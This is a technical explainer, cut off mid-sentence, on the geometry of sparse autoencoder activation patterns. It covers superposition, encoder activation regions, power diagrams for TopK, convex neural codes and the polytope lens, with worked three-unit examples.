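# The geometry of activation patterns in sparse neural representations

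## What sparse units are and which shapes can be measured

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one for each of its neurons, called an activation vector. A list of 768 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, so a layer that has processed a million words has produced a million points. A sparse representation describes each point with a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, in the hope that the few non-zero entries stand for things a person can recognise. Each entry in this longer list is a unit, and the set of units that are non-zero on an input is that input's activation pattern. The geometry of activation patterns covers where in the space a given unit is active, how the units' directions lie relative to one another, and what shapes the points form.

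### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron can sometimes be interpreted on its own, but often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

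One explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Call a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

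$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. The strengths can be complicated functions of the input; only this last step is linear. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), the vector for an image of an elephant and a pink ball should be close to the sum of the vectors for the elephant and the ball. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adopts a broader version of the hypothesis that gives a feature a whole subspace instead of one direction, so a property with several degrees of freedom can occupy a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace.

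A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the representation of more features than that, along directions that are not all perpendicular. The price is interference. If all directions have length one, a reading along the direction of feature $i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

and everything after $f_i$ is false signal from other features. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can afford this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few features are then present together to interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false readings.

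Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in which two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Bricken and colleagues add a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron turns on for one feature and about 0.7 if it turns on for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Superposition therefore has to be defined in terms of the angles between feature directions. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

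### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from the vectors alone. This is sparse coding, a method that vision researchers applied to photographs in the 1990s. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the problem as a search for a matrix $D$ of directions and a non-negative code $z$ for each vector $x$ that together minimise

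$$\sum_x \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises codes with many or large entries and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Classical methods solve an optimisation problem to find the code of each vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this with one cheap layer, the encoder, which computes the code directly. For activation vectors with $n$ entries and an SAE with $M$ units, usually with $M$ much larger than $n$, the equations are

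$$p = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(z),$$

sometimes with an extra term to revive units that have stopped being active. The numbers in $p$ are the pre-activations, $\sigma$ is the activation function, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $S$ is the sparsity penalty. Some versions subtract a bias from $x$ first, which changes nothing essential.

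Unit $i$ thus has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$, written $e_i$, helps determine when the unit is active. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is what the unit adds to the reconstruction, and the $M$ columns form the dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) starts training with the two sets of vectors equal, but they can diverge during training.

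Three activation functions are in common use.

- ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero: $z_i = \max(p_i, 0)$. It does not guarantee sparsity, so training usually adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$. That penalty also pushes down the values of units that ought to be active.
- JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold $\theta_i$: $z_i = p_i$ if $p_i > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with an L0 penalty, which counts the active units and ignores how large their values are.
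- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty at all. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code, so an input can have fewer than $k$ active units.

The L1 penalty can be lowered without making the activations sparser. Halving every encoder weight and bias while doubling every decoder column halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to fix every decoder column at length one. Anyone measuring a dictionary should check whether this was done, because inner products between columns equal the cosines of their angles only when the columns have length one.

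A unit is not necessarily a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, training on reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Convex shapes in the plane

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a disc but not of a crescent. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If the points are nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. It consists of all weighted averages $\sum_i a_i v_i$ of the points $v_i$, with weights $a_i \geq 0$ that sum to one. The hull of finitely many points is called a polytope, which in the plane is a polygon.

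A simplex is a polytope with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a line segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners with exactly one possible set of weights, called its barycentric coordinates. The centre of a square has more than one set because it is the midpoint of both diagonals. Reading a mixture off a point's position therefore requires a simplex. A point with one non-zero weight is at a corner, a point with two is on an edge, and a point with three is on a triangular face (or in the interior, if the simplex is a triangle).

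A cone is the set of all weighted sums of given vectors where the weights are non-negative but can add up to any amount. Two vectors drawn from the origin, for example, generate the infinite wedge between them. SAE codes are normally non-negative, so when only units 1 and 2 are active, the reconstruction minus the decoder bias lies in the wedge between the decoder vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$.

The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all points obtained by adding a point in one to a point in the other. For example, the sum of two segments that start at the origin and point in different directions is a parallelogram, and the sum of a triangle and a small disc is a slightly larger triangle with rounded corners. When two properties vary independently and their contributions add, the result should be a Minkowski sum.

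A polyhedral region, such as a half-plane or a wedge, has finitely many flat boundaries. Unlike a polytope, it can extend to infinity.

### Three objects that go by the name of geometry

Papers on SAEs write about "the geometry" of quite different things, and a shape in one of them need not appear in the others.

**Activation regions.** *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit's region as the set of activation vectors on which it is active. The region of a group of units is the overlap of their individual regions, with every other unit free to be on or off. The region of a full pattern is smaller because it fixes the state of every unit. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a single unit's region is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, the region also depends on the competing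 units and need not be convex, although each set of points that share the same top $k$ units is a convex cell of a power diagram. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) notes that this division of space depends only on the encoder, so changing the decoder does not move any boundaries.

The shape of the **dictionary** is the arrangement of its decoder columns, drawn as arrows from the origin. If the columns have length one, their inner products $d_i \cdot d_j$ determine this arrangement up to rotation and reflection. Measuring it takes no data and, according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), only seconds per dictionary. The drawback, which that paper also notes, is that a dead unit, one that is never active on the data, still has a column and still affects the measurement. More generally, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, distinguishes the claim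 that a decoder column matches a feature's direction from the claim that the unit is active when the feature is present.

The **activation cloud** is the set of activation vectors. It depends on the network, the layer and the inputs, but not on the SAE. It may contain flat or curved pieces. On a curved piece, many units may each be active on a short stretch. This arrangement is called tiling, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares it to cells in the visual cortex that each prefer one edge angle. The SAE's reconstructions cannot substitute for the activation vectors, because with $k$ active units every reconstruction lies in a cone of at most $k$ dimensions, shifted by the decoder bias. Flat pieces found among the reconstructions may therefore come from the SAE.

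### Three units in a plane

Take a layer with two neurons and a hand-built SAE with three units, whose dictionary directions have length one and stand 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement as a worked example. To two decimals,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each pair of directions in the dictionary has inner product $-0.5$. If three features lie along these directions, a feature of strength 1 along $d_1$ gives a reading of 1 along $d_1$ and a false reading of $-0.5$ along each of the other two.

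In this example, the encoder vectors equal the dictionary directions and all biases are zero, so $p_i = d_i \cdot x$. Each choice of activation function divides the plane differently. The last column of the table shows the result for the point $0.9\,d_1 + 0.6\,d_2$, where the first two features are both present.

| Activation function | Division of the plane | Active units at (0.60, 0.52) |
|---|---|---|
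| ReLU | Six 60-degree wedges, alternately with one and two active units | Unit 1 at 0.60, unit 2 at 0.15 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | Seven regions: a triangle around the origin with no active unit, three regions with one, three with two | Unit 1 at 0.60 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | Three 120-degree wedges with one active unit each | Unit 1 at 0.60 |

The low values come from interference. Unit 2 should read 0.6, but the first feature contributes $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$, which leaves 0.15. No encoder in the table has all three units active at once, because the three pre-activations sum to zero at every point of the plane.

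The empty triangle in the JumpReLU row is easy to mistake for the convex hull of the three dictionary directions. The empty triangle has corners at $(-1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, and the hull is a triangle of the same size, turned by 180 degrees. Raising the thresholds to 0.7 enlarges the empty triangle but leaves the hull unchanged, because the hull depends only on the dictionary directions.

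The shape of the cloud depends on how the features combine. If only one is present at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1, the activation vectors lie on three spokes. If any two can be present with independent strengths, each pair fills a parallelogram, the Minkowski sum of two spokes, and the three parallelograms together make a regular hexagon. If all three can be present but their strengths always sum to one, the vectors fill the triangle with corners $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the strengths are each vector's barycentric coordinates.

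In that last case the activation patterns represent the cloud poorly. For example, strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the activation vector $(0.25, 0.09)$. Only unit 1 is then active with ReLU, and no unit is active with JumpReLU. If the vectors are spread evenly over the triangle, the JumpReLU encoder has no active unit on two thirds of them and exactly one on the rest. An analyst who looked only at which units are active together would conclude that the three features never occur together, even though almost every input contains all three.

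### Choosing what to measure

| Object | What the measurement needs | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Activation regions | Encoder weights, biases and activation function | On which activation vectors is this unit, or this set of units, active? |
| Dictionary | Decoder matrix | Which units add similar, opposite or unrelated directions to the reconstruction? |
| Activation cloud | Activation vectors from chosen inputs | What shape do inputs of a given kind form in the network? |

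Some questions depend on two of the objects. For instance, whether a unit picks out a concept depends on where its region lies and where the concept's examples fall in the cloud. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that the region of a group of ReLU units is convex in the full space, but the part of it that the data occupy need not be.

The claim that a network arranges the days of the week in a ring could mean three things. The network's activation vectors for the seven days might form a ring, which one can check by collecting and examining those vectors, without an SAE. Seven SAE units might have decoder columns that point around a circle, which one can check from the decoder matrix without running any inputs. Or neighbouring days might activate overlapping sets of SAE units, which one can check by running the encoder on the activation vectors and comparing the patterns.

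## Mapping the regions in which the same units are active

With ReLU or JumpReLU, unit $i$ switches on where its pre-activation $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ passes its threshold $\theta_i$, which is zero for ReLU. The points of exact equality form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions). It stands at right angles to the encoder vector $e_i$. An activation vector $x$ lies at distance

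$$\frac{|e_i \cdot x + b_i - \theta_i|}{\|e_i\|}$$

from it, and this is how far $x$ would have to move for the unit to change state.

The hyperplanes of all $M$ units cut the space into regions, and mathematicians call the whole a hyperplane arrangement. The region of a pattern $S$ consists of the points that satisfy one inequality per unit:

$$e_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad e_j \cdot x + b_j < \theta_j \ \text{ for } j \notin S.$$

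Each inequality defines a half-space. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so a full pattern has either one polyhedral region or none.

### How many regions there are

One line cuts the plane into two regions, and a second line that crosses the first makes four. A third line meets the other two at two points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two, which brings the total to seven. Three units have eight patterns of active and inactive states, so one pattern has no region. In the missing pattern, every unit is in the opposite state from the one it has on the triangle that the lines enclose. In the JumpReLU example with thresholds of 0.5, no unit is active on the triangle, so the three units are never all active together.

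The same argument, repeated for each added hyperplane, gives the largest possible number of regions for $M$ units in $n$ dimensions:

$$R(M, n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{M}{j}.$$

Here $\binom{M}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ units out of $M$. Three lines in a plane give $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ regions. Special alignments lower the count. With ReLU and zero biases, all three lines pass through the origin and make only six regions. Budd and colleagues give $2^M$ as the number of regions for ReLU and JumpReLU, but that many are possible only if there are no more units than dimensions. For 12,288 units in a 768-dimensional space, the formula gives a maximum of about $2^{4139}$ regions. This is a tiny fraction of the $2^{12288}$ conceivable patterns, but still far too many to list.

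A million activation vectors fall in at most a million regions, so an analyst records the patterns that occur and tests selected others. A linear program, which finds the best point under linear constraints, can determine whether an unobserved pattern has a region. If the program maximises the distance to the nearest hyperplane, it also gives the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region. The radius needs a cap because some regions hold balls of any size. A tiny radius means a slight change in the weights could remove the region. Even a large region may contain no vector that the network ever produces.

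### TopK regions as power diagrams

With TopK, a unit's state depends on the other units, so no single hyperplane marks where it switches on. Budd and colleagues describe the regions with a power diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram first subtracts a weight $\alpha_i$ from the squared distance to each centre $\mu_i$, so that a larger weight gives a larger cell:

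$$\text{power distance from } x \text{ to centre } i \;=\; \|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i.$$

A $K$-th order power diagram has one cell for each set $S$ of $K$ centres. The cell contains the points whose power distance to every centre in $S$ is smaller than their power distance to any centre outside $S$.

Their theorem states that the regions of a TopK encoder are exactly the cells of a $K$-th order power diagram, and that every such diagram comes from some TopK encoder. The translation is

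$$\mu_i = e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 2b_i + \|e_i\|^2, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_i - \|\mu_i\|^2\right).$$

Substituting these values shows why it works:

$$\|x - e_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|x\|^2 - 2\,(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every unit, so the $K$ smallest power distances belong to the units with the $K$ largest pre-activations. The diagram is also an ordinary power diagram with one centre per set of units, at the average of their encoder vectors:

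$$\nu_S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} e_i, \qquad \beta_S = \|\nu_S\|^2 + \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i \in S} b_i.$$

Suppose the three encoder vectors are again 120 degrees apart, but unit 1 has a bias of 0.3 and the other biases are zero.

| $K$ | Active units | Centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.55 |
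| 2 | 1 and 3 | (0.25, −0.43) | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 |

For $K = 1$ the cells are three 120-degree wedges that meet at $(-0.2, 0)$. Without the bias they would meet at the origin, so the bias enlarges unit 1's cell. For example, the point $(-0.1, 0.1)$ is nearer to centre 2, with squared distances of 1.22 to centre 1 and 0.75 to centre 2. Subtracting the weights gives power distances of −0.38 and −0.25, so unit 1 is active.

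For $K = 2$ the wedges meet at the same corner but point the opposite way, because two units are active exactly where the third has the lowest pre-activation. Unit 1 is now active on two of the three wedges. Their union covers 240 degrees, so it is not convex, although each wedge is.

Not every power diagram with the right number of cells can arise in this way. With four units and $K = 2$ there are six centres, and they must form three pairs with a common midpoint, since the centres for units 1 and 2 and for units 3 and 4 average to the mean of all four encoder vectors, and so do the other two pairs. The corners of a regular pentagon together with its middle do not pair off like this. (Budd and colleagues offer the corners of a regular hexagon as their counterexample, but that one fails: an equilateral triangle and its centre have exactly those points as pairwise averages.)

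Many TopK implementations also apply a ReLU, which leaves the regions of full patterns convex. With this ReLU, a pattern with fewer than $K$ active units has the same region as under plain ReLU, and the region of a pattern with $K$ active units is its power cell intersected with half-spaces.

### What the SAE computes inside a region

Within a region, the set of active units is fixed, so the SAE is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). At the boundaries between regions, the reconstruction is continuous for ReLU but jumps for JumpReLU and TopK.

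Budd and colleagues compare this with two other ways to summarise points region by region. The clustering method k-means replaces every point with the mean of its region. Local principal component analysis (PCA) adds the directions in which the region's points vary most, and is the most accurate affine map for given regions. The SAE's accuracy should fall between the two, and on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than k-means and a higher one than local PCA. The SAE is less accurate than local PCA because all its regions share one dictionary. But a unit in the SAE adds the same direction wherever it is active, whereas in local PCA the first principal direction in one region is unrelated to the first in another.

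The decoder does not affect the regions' boundaries, so one can hold the regions fixed and solve for the best decoder exactly by least squares. Budd and colleagues built a training method that alternates this step with ordinary encoder updates. On images of handwritten digits, it clearly beat standard training when data were scarce. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, it helped ReLU SAEs but was unstable for TopK SAEs unless $K$ was large. Even at $K = 320$ and $K = 640$, it did worse than standard training, slightly with little or plenty of data and substantially with a medium amount.

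### Patterns that convex regions cannot produce

Neuroscientists face the reverse problem because they record which neurons fire together and want to infer the regions. A place cell, for example, fires when an animal is in one roughly convex part of its surroundings. *What makes a neural code convex?* (Curto, Gross and colleagues, 2015) defines a code as the set of all patterns that occur. A code is convex if open convex sets (sets that exclude their boundaries), one per neuron, can produce exactly those patterns in a space of some dimension. *The neural ring* (2012) shows that suitable regions exist for any code if they need not be convex, so there is nothing to test without the convexity requirement.

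In the code {none, 1, 2, 13, 23}, 13 denotes the pattern in which units 1 and 3 are active. Unit 3 is active only with exactly one of units 1 and 2. If unit 3's region is convex, it contains the straight segment from any point $p$ with pattern 13 to any point $q$ with pattern 23. Somewhere along that segment, unit 1 must switch off and unit 2 must switch on.

- If unit 1 switches off first, unit 3 is active alone for a stretch, but the code has no pattern 3.
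- If unit 2 switches on first, all three are active for a stretch, but the code has no pattern 123.
- If both switch at the same point, that point lies on the boundary of both regions. Open sets exclude their boundaries, so unit 3 is again active alone there.

Unit 3's region must therefore consist of two separate pieces, one inside unit 1's region and one inside unit 2's. *Sparse Neural Codes and Convexity* (Jeffs, Omar and colleagues, 2015) gives this argument for the same code with the units renumbered.

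Convex regions can produce these five patterns if they need not be open. On a line, let unit 3 be active from −1 to 1, unit 1 from −2 up to and including 0, and unit 2 from just above 0 to 2. All three regions are intervals, hence convex, and they produce exactly the five patterns. *Every Binary Code Can Be Realized by Convex Sets* (2017) proves that every code has such a realization when the sets need not be open. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active only strictly above its threshold, so its region is open and these constructions do not apply.

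A pattern is maximal if no larger pattern in the code contains it. *On open and closed convex codes* (2016) proves that a code is convex if it contains every intersection of its maximal patterns, meaning the set of units they share. For up to four units, Curto and colleagues show that the reverse also holds, which gives a quick test for convexity. Jeffs and colleagues show that a code with any number of units, but at most two active at a time, is convex exactly when it contains the intersection of every two of its patterns, and that three dimensions are then enough. The example is not convex because 13 and 23 share unit 3 but the pattern 3 is missing.

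With five or more units, the quick test can reject a code that is convex. For example, Curto and colleagues draw convex regions for a code with maximal patterns 123, 134 and 145, even though all three contain unit 1 and unit 1 is never active alone. They also show that no algorithm can find all the patterns that this kind of obstruction makes compulsory for every possible code. An analyst with thousands of units should therefore apply the test to groups of three or four, ignoring the other units each time, since leaving units out cannot make a convex code non-convex.

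### Applying the test to an SAE

Half-spaces are convex, so a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can only produce convex codes over the whole space. *A no-go theorem for one-layer feedforward networks* (2013) states this for any one-layer network. Half-spaces are a narrower class than convex sets, and *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (2016) notes that one layer cannot produce every convex code. There is no complete list of the codes it can produce, but *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex* (2018) proves a necessary condition that covers all but one of the obstructions known at the time.

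The patterns seen on real data can still form a non-convex code, because the data may not fall in every region. Suppose unit 3 is active on the word "bank", unit 1 on texts about rivers and unit 2 on texts about money, and only the five patterns above occur. With a ReLU encoder, the straight line from the activation vector for a river bank to the one for a savings bank must pass through points with pattern 3 or 123, but no text in the sample produces activation vectors there. This is evidence of a gap in the activation cloud, and it suggests that unit 3 covers two distinct groups of inputs.

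This evidence is fragile, however, because a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 inputs is missing from about 90 per cent of samples of 1,000. *A no-go theorem for one-layer feedforward networks* also points out that noise makes a non-convex code almost indistinguishable from other codes with the same maximal patterns. Maximal patterns alone cannot rule out a one-layer network, since such a network can produce any set of them.

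The test is uninformative for TopK. The three-unit example with $K = 2$ has exactly the patterns 12, 13 and 23. Patterns 12 and 13 share unit 1, but pattern 1 is missing, so the code is not convex. Pattern 1 is missing because unit 3 replaces unit 2 along a line where their pre-activations tie, not because of a problem with the data.

### Which concepts a single unit can isolate

To be active on all examples of a concept and on nothing else, a unit must have a region that fits where those examples lie. Hindupur and colleagues therefore infer that every encoder carries implicit assumptions about how concepts are laid out. They designed a fourth encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), for cases where concepts have curved boundaries or differ in the number of dimensions along which they vary, since the usual three encoders fit these cases poorly.

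| Encoder | Region where one unit is active | Concepts that one unit can isolate | Active units per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Variable |
| TopK | Union of pyramids with a common corner | Those that differ from others in angle | Fixed at $K$ |
| SpaDE | Union of convex polyhedra near a prototype | Those at a distance from all others | Variable |

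The TopK row holds for the encoder as Hindupur and colleagues define it, which has no separate bias for each unit. By the theorem of Budd and colleagues, if the biases are $b_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|e_i\|^2$, all the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero, so TopK selects the $K$ encoder vectors nearest to the input. A TopK encoder with biases can therefore separate concepts by distance too.

Their first experiment used six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distance 1 and 3 from the origin. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 units and scored individual units by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a unit's active points that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points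 on which the unit is active).

The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 for an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 for an inner one, which is the score of a half-plane that covers the whole inner cluster and two others of equal size. TopK did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. The geometry explains only part of the ReLU result, because a tilted half-plane can contain an inner cluster and just one outer cluster, for a score of about 0.67, and training did not find it. The scores also measure each unit separately. Several half-planes can jointly enclose an inner cluster, so the full pattern may identify a concept that no single unit does.

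In this experiment, all four encoders reached similar reconstruction errors at most sparsity levels. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that SAEs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and that these plots are not enough to show which concepts an SAE can pick out.

The second experiment placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with equal total variance but dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. A TopK SAE used the same number of units, $K$, on every cluster, and its error fell below 20 per cent of a cluster's variance only once $K$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster this happened at $K = 8$. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE SAEs used more units on the higher-dimensional clusters, and their error stayed below 20 per cent on nearly all of them. At one setting, the number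 of active SpaDE units almost equalled the dimension of each cluster.

### SpaDE: regions around prototypes

SpaDE gives each unit a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activation vectors, and computes

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\left(-\lambda\,\|x - w_1\|^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\,\|x - w_M\|^2\right).$$

Sparsemax moves a list of numbers to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and many entries usually become exactly zero. If $A$ is the set of active units, unit $m$ belongs to it when

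$$\|x - w_m\|^2 < \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A}\|x - w_j\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda |A|}.$$

An active unit's prototype can be farther from the input $x$ than the average active prototype, but only by a set margin. The quadratic terms in $x$ cancel, so the boundaries are flat and each full pattern again has a convex polyhedral region.

Two prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line show what $\lambda$ does. With $\lambda = 1$, the code at a point $x$ between them is $(1 - x,\ x)$, so both units are active throughout the interval. With $\lambda = 4$, both are active only between 0.375 and 0.625. As $\lambda$ grows, the overlap shrinks towards nothing and the regions approach Voronoi cells. Only the second unit is active to the right of 1, so a SpaDE region can extend indefinitely far from its prototype. Every input has at least one active unit, because the entries of $z$ sum to one.

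Hindupur and colleagues also tested SpaDE on real networks. In small language models trained on an artificial English-like grammar, its best units identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower. On activation vectors from the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, with 200 units per SAE, SpaDE had the most selective units for every class and reached an F1 of 1 for a few, including tench and French horn.

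These results favour SpaDE, but the experiments included only concepts that exclude one another. Each photograph had one class and each word had one part of speech, and every concept in the synthetic data was a compact cluster, which suits a distance-based encoder. If features add together, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, an activation vector with two strong features may be far from the prototypes of both. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best encoder in general, and they warn that it can split a concept into units for special cases.

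### The polytope lens

In 2022, before SAEs became the usual tool, some researchers proposed the polytope lens, the view that regions themselves carry meaning. These regions, called polytopes although they may extend to infinity, come from the network's own neurons, not from an SAE. Within each region, every neuron in the later layers of a ReLU network stays either on or off, so those layers compute one affine map. Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of a single neuron, so their maps are similar. The researchers concluded that a small group of neighbouring regions should have a single meaning even where a direction has several.

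"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" reports two main experiments. The first clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the on-off patterns also worked. The second experiment took pairs of images, counted the neurons whose on-off state differed, and divided by the distance between the activation vectors. This gave the number of boundaries per unit of distance, which was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and clearer in higher layers.

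The first experiment only weakly supports the idea that regions matter. A network that computes a smooth function treats nearby vectors alike, so clusters of nearby vectors should share a meaning whether or not regions matter. The proponents also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small and found that most of these had a single meaning too. A third prediction, that meaning changes where boundaries are dense, held only partly. When the proponents lengthened activation vectors in the image classifier, the predicted class often changed in stretches with few boundaries.

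Transformers raise a further difficulty because they apply layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a roughly standard length, each time a layer reads from the network's running state. The scaling factor depends on every feature present, so an unrelated feature could push a vector across a boundary. Training should therefore favour tying meanings to directions, which rescaling doesn't change. The proponents thought this reasonable, but replied that the two views agree when all boundaries pass through the origin, because the regions are then cones and rescaling a vector keeps it in the same cone.

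The same distinction applies to SAE encoders. A ReLU pattern depends only on a vector's direction when the biases are zero, but with thresholds it also depends on the vector's length. In the earlier JumpReLU example, halving the vector $(0.60, 0.52)$ lowers unit 1's pre-activation to 0.30 and leaves no unit active. Anyone comparing patterns across layers or models should check whether the vectors have the same typical length.

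The polytope lens also had no way to break a region's meaning into parts, such as "duck" and "sunny day". SAEs provide these parts by returning to directions. Later work on regions, including the power diagrams of Budd and colleagues, has mostly described SAE encoders or how deep networks fold space.

### Folding in deeper networks

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure folding along a straight line between two inputs. They record the activation patterns $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ at successive points and compare them by Hamming distance $d_H$, the number of neurons whose state differs:

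$$\chi = 1 - \frac{\max_i\, d_H(\pi_1, \pi_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d_H(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})}.$$

If no neuron switches back, the largest distance from the start equals the total number of switches, and $\chi$ is zero. If one neuron switches on and then off, the largest distance is 1, the total is 2, and $\chi$ is 0.5. A straight line crosses a hyperplane at most once, so $\chi$ is always zero for a single ReLU layer. Folding needs at least two hidden layers, because the boundaries of later layers bend and a line can cross them more than once.

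In networks trained on handwritten digits, with 60 hidden neurons arranged in two to ten layers, a summary of the largest folding values had a correlation of 0.987 with depth. That figure comes from the best of several random seeds and at most six depths, so it is suggestive at best. Width had a clearer effect, with the share of paths that had any folding rising from 0.35 for two layers of 30 neurons to 0.97 for two layers of 300.

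An SAE encoder has one layer, so with ReLU or JumpReLU any value of $\chi$ above zero indicates a bug. With TopK, however, a unit can enter the top $K$ along a line and drop out again. In the three-unit example with $K = 1$, the vertical line through $(0.5, 0)$ passes from unit 2's cell to unit 1's and then to unit 3's. The two crossings make four unit changes in total, but the distance from the starting pattern never exceeds 2, so $\chi$ is 0.5. Two TopK patterns with no unit in common differ in at most $2K$ units, no matter how far apart the activation vectors are. Hamming distance between TopK patterns can therefore be used to rank close neighbours, but not to distinguish distant vectors from very distant ones.

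## Testing whether a concept's examples can be separated by convex regions

The examples of a concept, such as photographs of a tench, form a set of activation vectors, just as a unit's activation region does. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat concept learning as comparing these two sets, and interpreting a unit as the same comparison in the other direction.

### Detection, separation and approximation

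Let $C$ be the examples of a concept and $D$ all the other data. A group of units picks out the activation vectors on which every unit in the group is active. Zhang and colleagues define three increasingly strict ways for a group to match a concept.

- **Detection:** every unit in the group is active on all of $C$. The group may be active on other data too, so a unit that is active on everything detects every concept.
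- **Separation:** in addition, each point of $D$ leaves at least one unit in the group inactive. Places where no data fall do not count.
- **Approximation:** the group's region matches $C$ throughout the space, including places where no data fall. A probability distribution $\nu$, which the analyst chooses, sets how much each place counts. The error is the total weight of the points that belong to one set but not the other.

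### Conditions for one unit and for several

A ReLU unit is active on a half-space. Zhang and colleagues prove that some ReLU unit separates $C$ from $D$ exactly when

$$\operatorname{conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

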